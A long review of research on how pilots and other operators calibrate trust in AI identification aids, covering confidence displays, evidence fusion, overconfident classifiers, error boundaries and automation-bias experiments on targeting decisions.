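A single percentage may not show why the software is unsure. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) separates four problems: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object, several sources may conflict, and the true identity may be missing from the list of possibilities. The transferable belief model is a way of combining evidence in which part of the belief based on each source can stay uncommitted, whereas ordinary probability must be divided entirely among the candidate identities.

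Suppose the data from one sensor give "friendly" a belief of 0.8 and leave 0.2 uncommitted, while the data from another give "hostile" 0.7 and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Multiplying the parts gives 0.24 for "friendly" (0.8 × 0.3), 0.14 for "hostile" (0.2 × 0.7) and 0.06 still uncommitted (0.2 × 0.3). The remaining 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) is conflict, because the contact cannot be both. If the method discarded the conflict and rescaled the rest, the pilot would see "friendly" at 55%. That looks like one weak identification, but it would hide two strong ones that contradict each other and the possibility that one of the sensors is following the wrong aircraft.

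Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a cockpit display that would show this. The proposal comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the U.S. Air Force's graduate school, and uses a related method called subjective logic. For each possible identity, the display would show belief, disbelief and ignorance, overall and by sensor. In their example, the overall result is "enemy" although one sensor supports "neutral". The pilot could then use other knowledge of the mission to decide which sensors to rely on, or look for more information. The software would collect and fuse the evidence under the pilot's supervision, and the pilot would make the final identification.

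The presentation reports no test with pilots. One reason for caution is that people pricing used cars in the experiment described earlier hardly changed their decisions when they saw that the model's two assessments disagreed. However, they could do little about the disagreement. A pilot may be able to turn a sensor towards the contact or call a controller, and knowing which sensors conflict would help the pilot choose between them. A fair trial would compare the display with a single percentage under time pressure, using both correct and incorrect identifications.

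### What people do with a stated confidence

Studies of AI users in other fields are less encouraging than the icing experiment. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 radiologists, oncologists and other clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with software that was right 81% of the time. High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust but led to overreliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the software. All participants used the versions of the software in the same order, so practice and fatigue could explain some of the differences between versions.

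When the software is confident, people can also become more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions was up to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. The effect is small, but a pilot who says "I'm sure" after seeing a confident label may only be repeating the software's estimate.

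*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, however, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

Participants in experiments on confidence displays usually have to give an answer, and one wrong answer counts as much as another. A pilot deciding whether to shoot can hold fire, even when unable to identify the contact any better than the software. Low confidence is a good reason to do so when a wrongful kill is worse than a missed enemy. Laboratory tests that score only accuracy may therefore undervalue confidence displays for weapons decisions. A useful test would count wrongful shots and missed enemies separately.

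*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI partners and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose work is also summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, found that stated confidence influenced whether people believed an answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. A crew that has seen a hundred correct labels may therefore pay little attention to a low confidence figure beside the next one.

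Asking people whether they trust a system is not enough to show how much they will rely on it. Nizri and colleagues changed how closely people's decisions followed a model's forecasts without changing the trust they reported. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) similarly found that aviators' answers about trust in automation were not enough to predict their use of it, and that higher mental workload increased their compliance. A confidence display that works in a quiet laboratory could therefore fail when a pilot is busiest and most inclined to accept the system's recommendations.

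### Numbers, words, trends and categories

A number is precise, but people do not take it at face value. Nizri and colleagues started from prospect theory, a description of how people weigh risks, according to which they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Its weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the value they used for Americans, 0.71, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers reversed the distortion by showing more extreme figures. In both of their tasks, rain forecasts and loan approvals, decisions then followed the model's predictions more closely than with calibrated figures alone.

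This correction would be risky in a cockpit because the display would show 90% for contacts that were hostile only 79% of the time. A pilot trained to compare the figure with a fixed threshold, or an automated rules-of-engagement assistant that did the same, would fire on weaker evidence than the commander intended. The correction is also tuned to the average member of the public, and trained aircrew may distort probabilities less or in other ways. Training pilots to read unadjusted figures seems safer than adjusting them for untrained readers.

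Words are quicker to hear over a radio, but their effect depends on the phrasing. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes hedging that lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. If every doubtful-sounding label makes a pilot more reluctant to accept advice, even when the advice is correct, the pilot has only moved from overreliance towards algorithm aversion.

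The display in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment showed recent confidence values as well as the current one, so pilots could see how confidence had changed. Two contacts may both read 90%, even though confidence in one rose steadily from 60% as new sensors picked it up and confidence in the other has jumped between 40% and 95% for the past minute. The jumps could mean that the software is attaching readings from two aircraft to one track. However, a trend takes longer to read than a single figure, and it would look more reassuring than it should if confidence climbed only because the same sensor kept repeating its reading.

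Confidence categories are the quickest to read. A likelihood alarm, for example, gives a graded warning instead of a plain yes or no. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* describes research that compared graded and yes-or-no alarms in simulated military missions. The graded alarm was meant to reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm after too many false ones.

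Confidence categories discard information that the pilot may need. Suppose a display labels everything above 80% as "high", but the pilot may fire only above 95%. If half the "high" labels have a 99% chance of being right and half have an 85% chance, the category as a whole is right 92% of the time, so a pilot who sees only the label should hold fire on all of them. A boundary at 95% would separate the two halves. Designers should therefore set the boundaries after the commander has set the firing threshold, and change them if the rules of engagement change.

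More detail about an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people difficult medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. When uncertainty was shown word by word, people agreed with the AI more. When it was shown for each step of the reasoning, they checked less elsewhere, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty marks instead. A single figure for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the three formats reliably improved accuracy. A cockpit display that gave a figure for every sensor could likewise take up time the pilot would have used to call a controller.

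### Explanations

An explanation gives reasons for an output, while a confidence figure shows only how confident the system is in it. In principle, those reasons let a person find the flaw in a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding its explanation left accuracy at 48.8% but increased people's confidence. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting its answer every time. With explanations, people neither used good advice more often nor got better at spotting bad advice.

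Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied a task nearer to military aviation. Their 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, after the event and without time pressure. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. The researchers included wrong answers with high confidence and correct answers with low confidence, so that nobody could succeed by following the confidence figure. One group had no explanations, a second had charts on a dashboard, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence.

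Accuracy rose from 62% without explanations to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. But when participants had first judged an alert correctly and the software was wrong, they kept their own answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and only 11% with the chatbot. Explanations raised overall accuracy because people accepted more of the advice, most of which was good, but they also made people worse at rejecting wrong advice, which is why a human reviewer is there. The software alone would have scored 70%, only four percentage points below the dashboard group.

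The content of the explanation seems to matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This result also supports giving pilots checkable facts about the contact.

### High confidence in unfamiliar aircraft

Even a well-designed display is only as reliable as the confidence figure it shows, and modern neural networks are often overconfident. The problem is worst for inputs unlike their training data. A classifier trained on three types of aircraft usually has to divide its confidence among those three, even when the contact is a fourth type.

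The final step of a typical classifier shows how this happens. The network gives each type a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

If a familiar aircraft scores 6, 2 and 1 against three aircraft types, the system gives the first type a probability of about 98%. If a new aircraft fits all three types badly and scores −4, −8 and −9, the first type still gets about 98%, because only the differences between the scores count. The display would show the same figure for a good match and for the least bad of three poor ones.

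One method of detecting unfamiliar inputs uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. It takes the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is about 6.0 for the first aircraft and −4.0 for the second. Engineers set a limit below which the software reports an unknown type. Another method measures how far the new input lies from the training examples, usually in the network's internal representation. It can catch an input that gets high scores but lies in a region where the network had no examples. A third method, which requires more computation, trains several networks separately and compares their answers. The answers tend to match on familiar inputs, because the networks were trained to give the same answers there, and may differ elsewhere.

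Each method can miss an unfamiliar aircraft that produces familiar readings. An enemy may arrange this with a decoy or a transmitter that imitates another radar. Separately trained networks may make the same mistake if they learned from the same incomplete data. Retraining between flights, as in Lockheed Martin's test, can add a new emitter to the list, but too late for the first crew that meets it.

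The icing project shows how good test results can hide this weakness. In a simulation, its neural network's error exceeded 1% of the range from a clean to a typically iced aircraft only 0.31% of the time. Bragg and colleagues attribute this mainly to an accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in a real aircraft. They also found that the downdraught in a long atmospheric wave can reduce aircraft performance much as ice does. A network trained without examples of such waves could mistake one for ice, and a confidence figure tested only on icing flights would not warn the pilot.

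Software that detects an unfamiliar input should alert the operator with something other than a low percentage. "60% hostile" may mean that the evidence is balanced between two known types, while "unlike any known type" means that the percentages themselves have little value. HENSOLDT, a German sensor manufacturer, and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB (2025) illustrate a related idea in a design for submarine periscope software, where a warning across the main image indicates that the classifier needs the user's help to identify an object.

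Such warnings are sometimes false, and where unfamiliar aircraft are rare, most may be false even with a good detector. That may be acceptable if a warning returns the contact to "unknown" and prompts the pilot to look for other evidence. But if the warning also removes a correct missile warning from the display, the result could be fatal. The detector's threshold, like the threshold for firing, must therefore depend on which mistake does more harm.

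## Experiments on whether pilots know when the automation will fail

A pilot who knows when the software tends to go wrong has some protection even when the software's stated confidence is misleading. Psychologists call a person's idea of how a system behaves a mental model. A mental model of failure is an operator's rule for when the system goes wrong, such as "doubt the identity if only one sensor has the contact". Researchers have tested how people learn such rules, whether telling them the rule helps, and whether pilots' trust and behaviour follow it.

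### Simple and consistent errors

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) compares a system's error boundary with a person's mental model of it. The error boundary labels each pair of input x and system output h(x) "right" or "wrong". The mental model is the person's rule for when to trust the system. It labels x′, the features of the case that the person can see, "trust" or "don't trust". Where the two differ, the person follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice.

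The researchers studied this with an online game in which an AI called Marvin advised whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept the advice or press a button that gave the correct answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so earning well depended on learning when Marvin was wrong.

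One player's Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake she began overriding it on small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. She learned to override it on those too, then made another mistake on a red one. She made most of her wrong decisions before about round 45, and eventually worked out that the colour didn't matter.

Players scored higher when a single combination of features, such as red and square, caused Marvin's errors than when either of two combinations did. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features. The share of players making the best choice rose with practice in versions where Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the problem group but was always right about the rest. That share stayed close to 50% when Marvin failed on 85% of the problem group and also on 15% of the other objects.

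The payments may explain part of this last result. A single loss cancelled four gains, so accepting Marvin's advice made money on average only if it was right more than 80% of the time. With 15% errors among the ordinary objects, accepting earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. Some players may have pressed the button out of caution, even if they had noticed the pattern. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 players in each condition to remove careless ones, so the results describe the better players.

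The game was easier than flying in two ways. Its button always gave the right answer for free, whereas a pilot's second source can be wrong. Players also found out after every object whether they had chosen well, whereas a pilot who holds fire may never learn what the contact was. Crews can't make dozens of mistakes with a real weapon system to learn its faults, so a simulator has to present those faults.

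### Why a more accurate update can make the team worse

Users form their idea of a system's competence over many interactions, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out, and a software update can suddenly make that idea wrong. Bansal and colleagues found in an earlier study that an update can reduce a team's performance even when the new version is more accurate.

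Suppose software identifies 80 of every 100 contacts correctly, and its 20 errors are all on low-flying aircraft. The pilot knows this, checks every low-flying contact by other means and corrects 18 of the 20 errors, so the pilot and software together identify 98 of the 100 contacts correctly. Engineers then release a version that makes only 10 errors, but on high-flying contacts, where the pilot has learned to accept the software's identifications.

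| Software version and pilot's rule | Software alone | Pilot and software |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, pilot checks low contacts | 80% | 98% |
| New version with errors on high contacts, pilot still checks low ones | 90% | 88% |
| New version with errors on high contacts, pilot has learned which to check | 90% | 99% |
| Different new version with half the old errors and no new ones, pilot still checks low contacts | 90% | 98% |

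The first update halves the software's errors but makes the team's errors six times as common until the pilot learns the new rule. Bansal and colleagues measure this risk by backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Compatibility is 87.5% (70 of 80) for the first update, which introduced errors in cases the old version got right, and 100% for the update that only removed errors. The researchers recommend training new versions with a penalty for errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system.

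If the old version sometimes marks airliners as hostile, that is a good reason to install an update without waiting for compatibility, but crews would still need to be told where the new errors are before they fly with it. Lockheed Martin retrained a model within minutes for use on the next flight, which leaves little time to find such errors.

### Telling people why an aid errs

In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published three experiments in which students used an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, including when that trust was unwarranted.

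Explaining an aid's errors therefore reduced algorithm aversion but could produce automation bias. One likely reason is that an explanation makes a mistake seem understandable without showing which answers are wrong. Knowing that an aid can confuse a shadow with a person makes its past errors easier to excuse, but it helps with the next slide only if the viewer has time to look for a suspicious shadow and can tell whether one is there.

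A more useful briefing would tell crews how often the software is right under conditions they can recognise. It might state that the software identifies contacts correctly 95% of the time when two sensors have the contact, but 60% of the time when only one does. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such statements behaviour descriptions, which are details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Developers have to find out through testing what the system has learned before they can write these descriptions. The 60% figure also gives the pilot a rate to compare with the threshold for firing, which Dzindolet's explanation did not provide.

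### Watching software fly a dogfight

A pilot who supervises an autopilot in a dogfight must notice a fault within seconds while also doing other work. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes displays designed for this situation. One showed whether the software classed the aircraft as attacking, defending or neutral. Another showed the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of the direction and force of the next manoeuvre. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute. The software revised its assessments several times a second, so designers had to slow the displays to a rate people could follow.

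Taylor uses a practical definition of overtrust, in which pilots believe the software is better than they are at a task when it is worse. Suppose the software succeeds 80% of the time, the pilot would succeed 60% of the time, and the pilot thinks the software succeeds 95% of the time. Lee and See would call this overtrust because the pilot's estimate is too high. Under Taylor's definition it isn't, because the software is still better than the pilot and handing over the task is the right decision. The false belief would still matter if the pilot stopped watching for the 20% of cases in which the software fails.

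The Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the U.S. military's advanced research agency, developed dogfighting software that later flew in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its researchers looked for signs of trust in pilots' eye movements and in how they used the software's controls. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, by Highland, Schnell and colleagues, describes related work in which nine pilots managed a mission in real flight while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, their mental workload and their performance on the mission task. They found possible real-time indicators of trust, but left classifying that trust as appropriate, excessive or insufficient to future work. Eye movements alone can't show whether a pilot who rarely checks the autopilot trusts it too much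 or has judged it correctly.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which the programme partly funded, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autopilot and their other tasks. Participants did combat tasks other than flying during live manoeuvres, with and without the system, while an autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. The published abstract does not give the number of pilots or the size of these effects.

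These results are promising for pilots' workload but don't show that pilots became better at catching the autopilot's faults. Trust should rise only if the autopilot deserves it, and a pilot can do better at mission tasks by watching the autopilot less. A direct test would introduce faults at unpredictable moments and compare how many pilots noticed in time with and without the attention system. It should include faults that the attention system misses, because a pilot who waits for a cue before checking the autopilot could overlook a fault that triggers no cue.

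### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

Questionnaires are easier to run than tests with hidden faults, but *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that aviators' stated trust did not predict their use of automation. The USAARL experiment involved 17 U.S. Army aviators with an average of about 2,190 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials on a computer simulation, they had to track a target, manage resources, answer communications and monitor systems, all at once. They could hand any task to the automation on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

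The questionnaires measured the aviators' general tendency to trust technology and, after each trial, their trust in the automation. The type of task predicted when they used the automation better than either measure of trust did. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores but not with lower reported workload.

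Aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. This may reflect poor calibration, but the difference may also have been hard to notice in five minutes, because the researchers lowered reliability by changing the automation's response times and performance limits. Another possibility is that automation that is 70% reliable performs better than a person doing four tasks at once, in which case handing tasks over to it is sensible at either level.

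The experiment found no link between trust and use, but that result is also uncertain. With 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The link between workload and compliance is clearer, but it may be harmless, because prompts appeared when aviators were falling behind, which is often when help is most useful. It would be dangerous if busy crews accepted bad prompts as readily as good ones.

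A second experiment did find that scores on one questionnaire tracked behaviour. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. The participants flew four missions against enemy air defences with the help of four drones. In each mission they had to decide which of five contacts were real targets and which were decoys. A combined sensor confidence above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack, and participants could open each drone's readings to check it.

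Scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.48 with compliance, but trust ratings that participants entered during the mission, on a scale of 1 to 5, had no significant relationship with it. A correlation of 0.48 leaves about three quarters of the variation in compliance unexplained. Part of the correlation probably arose because good recommendations raised both trust and compliance, so it doesn't show that, among pilots using the same software, those who report more trust will follow more of its advice.

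Participants' trust also depended on how a mission began. When the first three recommendations were right and the last two wrong, trust stayed close to its level in a mission where all five were right. The reverse order kept trust close to its level in a mission where all five were wrong. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. However, the mission that began well also had more correct recommendations (three rather than two), and the paper's text and table assign the sequences to different missions. If the finding holds, a pilot could keep trusting a sensor after it is damaged or jammed mid-flight.

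Questionnaires are still useful for finding out what crews dislike or misunderstand. Designers would learn more from questions about a particular function and condition, such as whether the pilot would act on an identity from one sensor at night. A high trust score is not in itself a good result, because the right level of trust depends on whether the system works.

### One faulty drone in a group

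A pilot who commands several drones also has to decide whether a fault in one is a reason to doubt the others. In 2009, Keller and Rice found that errors by unreliable parts of a system reduced people's trust in the reliable parts. Researchers call this the contagion or pull-down effect.

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in experienced fighter pilots. Mator and Piper describe the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. Pilots in a cockpit simulator supervised four drones in six scenarios. In four scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself, and a controller pointed this out if the pilot had not reported it within 20 seconds. The pilot then chose one of the four drones to strike an important ground target.

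*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment with thirteen pilots. A faulty drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others, though supervising it took more mental effort. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and the result needed replication. The fault was also obvious and brief, so pilots had little reason to suspect a problem with the other drones.

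Trusting each drone separately is sensible if the fault has a local cause, such as a damaged engine. If all four drones run the same software, a fault in one justifies some loss of trust in the rest. The researchers varied whether the four drones were of one type or two, which made no significant difference to trust. Lyons suggested that the scenario may have given pilots too little reason to care about the types. A stronger test would be to tell pilots whether the fault came from shared software or from one damaged part, and see whether they changed which drone they chose for the strike.

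### Blaming the wrong adviser

People can also misjudge which part of a system failed when they learn the outcome only at the end. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video-game players commanded a naval battle with two AI advisers. One recommended how many of five aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, had 30 seconds for each, and saw their final score at the end.

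Defensive timing affected the score most. Players did best by sending defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to send several at once as soon as enemies arrived. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often delayed their attack in the next game but defended the same way, even though attack timing had less effect on the score. After heavy losses, players also tended to become more defensive overall, although a somewhat riskier defence would have served them better.

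Parakh and Feigh infer that the players blamed the wrong decisions. The players may instead have been trying one change at a time, which is reasonable with only six games and no explanation of the scores. Either way, they had little chance to learn what the defence adviser got wrong. Military crews could have the same difficulty if debriefings cover only the mission's outcome. A replay that shows each recommendation beside what was actually there would let a crew learn the error boundary, as Bansal's players did from feedback after every choice.

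### Controllers who know their tools' limits

People can work safely with a tool they know to be unreliable in places, as air traffic controllers do. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and talked with 12 of them. The controllers use software that warns when aircraft may come too close together. One controller recalled that at least half of the conflicts flagged by one tool "were never conflicts", so controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Another estimated that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", and had learned where to be cautious from being misled by it before.

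Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map of where a tool deserves more trust and where it deserves less. Controllers update it through daily use and by swapping tips with colleagues on the same shift. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, provided its users can recognise when to doubt it.

The study did not measure how often controllers dismissed a real conflict, and people can't report a tool's errors that they didn't notice. Controllers are also well placed for this kind of learning, because they see many warnings, can check them against a radar display, and soon find out whether two aircraft would have come close. Fighter pilots may go a whole career without a real chance to find out whether a "hostile" label was correct. They would have to get most of this experience in simulators, where they can learn only the faults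 that the designers know about.

### Whether learned systems have limits this simple

A controller can understand why a tool that projects flight paths forward raises a false alarm, for example because it has no information that one aircraft is about to turn. The faults of a neural network that identifies aircraft may be harder to describe. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a model's errors may look random to its user. The model may misclassify some cases near the boundary between two classes because it uses a simpler general rule. It may lack information that the outcome depends on. Or it may use features the user cannot see.

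The last of these is a particular problem for sensor fusion. Two contacts may have the same height, speed and symbol on the pilot's display but differ in a detail of the radar signal that makes the software right about one and wrong about the other. The errors could then follow an exact rule and still seem random to the pilot. Showing that detail would help only if the pilot could interpret it, and each added feature makes the pattern harder to find, as it did for the game's players.

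Designers can make a model's limits simpler, but this sometimes makes the model less accurate. Suppose one model is right about 95 of 100 contacts, with errors that the pilot cannot predict. A second model is right about only 92, but all eight errors are among the 20 contacts that a single sensor detected. If the pilot accepts the second model's other 80 answers, judges those 20 contacts by other means and gets 16 right, the team reaches 96%, compared with 95% for accepting all of the first model's answers. If the pilot gets only 14 right, the team reaches 94% and the first model is better. The choice therefore depends on how good the pilot's other evidence is, which a test of the software alone cannot measure.

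Little research exists to guide such choices, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with the AI. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) draws on experience of flight-testing autonomous combat aircraft to propose a common manual for crews, which would rate risk by how difficult a task is for the software. The ratings would have to come from tests of the software, because a pilot's sense of what is difficult may be a poor guide. For example, a network may identify a distant aircraft that no pilot could recognise, but fail on a familiar one carrying an unusual load.

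A simple error boundary has a military drawback, because an enemy can learn it too. If software misidentifies any aircraft that switches off its radar and flies low, enemy pilots who discover this will do it deliberately. An error that was rare in testing would then become common in combat. Crews who know the rule can check those contacts by other means, but commanders would have to keep the rule secret and watch for signs that the enemy had learned it.

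## Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice about targets

A pilot may know where the software tends to fail and still accept its advice over their own judgment. Researchers have tested this by asking people to identify a target or approve an attack, giving them advice, and recording how they responded. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people dropped correct answers because a machine's random advice contradicted them. In others, they were less willing to act on a machine's advice than on a human's. Part of the conflict comes from how researchers counted errors.

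### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

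Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their statistical model predicted that people with the least background would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The predicted rate was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little experience rely on it too much, and people with more experience know its limits.

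The rates alone don't establish this, because they count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. A low rate could mean good judgment or stubbornness. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

Even so, few participants had much background in AI. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to gain experience, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so most had a good reason to listen to advice. Nobody had told them that it would be wrong half the time.

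### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the picture against a guide.

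| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Did not change after correct AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

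The last row comes from a model of 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its rates are about twice as high as those in the second row, mainly because the second row's denominator also includes trials with correct advice, which were about half of the total. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

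The similar figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of rounds, would produce about 519 trials in total, and 516 were analysed. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580 trials, and 1,592 were analysed. The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer after receiving correct advice would be counted as having rejected it.

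A rough adjustment for the accuracy of first answers suggests that the two groups differed more than they appear to. If half the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice about 258 times and changed their answer about 29 of those times. They got 77% of practice rounds right. If their first answers in the test were as accurate, only about 59 of the 258 needed correcting, and they accepted the correction about half the time. The public got 52% of practice rounds right, so by the same reasoning about 382 of their first answers needed correcting, and they accepted the correction about 20% of the time. These estimates are uncertain because practice had no time limit, so first answers in the test were probably less accurate. But the published figures don't establish that cadets were as averse to good advice as civilians, or that either group rejected good advice much more often than it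 followed bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues recognise another problem with calling these cases algorithm aversion, which is that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. In the larger survey, people who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

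Cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a "high-confidence" adviser, said to have "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% of trials with a "low-confidence" one, said to be still in testing and training. (The paper's summary table gives cadets' overall rate as 14%, about twice the 6.5% in its text, so the ratio between the two conditions is safer to use than the rates.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The descriptions concerned the adviser's past and, unlike a confidence display, gave no information about the aircraft on the screen.

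Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but it could not make them more accurate, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. In the larger survey, the description mainly affected people who already trusted AI more than average.

The test was also very different from a pilot's work. The cadets, most of whom will never fly, looked at still pictures, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools had become much more familiar. They could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

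### Giving way to a machine that guesses

Participants deferred to advice more readily in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments simulating drone campaigns. The first had 135 students, and the second had 423 adults online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then returned without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

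The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

| Result | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first identification, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

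Participants who reversed their answers had been less sure of them. Among students, their average confidence was about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. Participants were also more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, so they had some sense of their own mistakes. When the robot agreed with them, they became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

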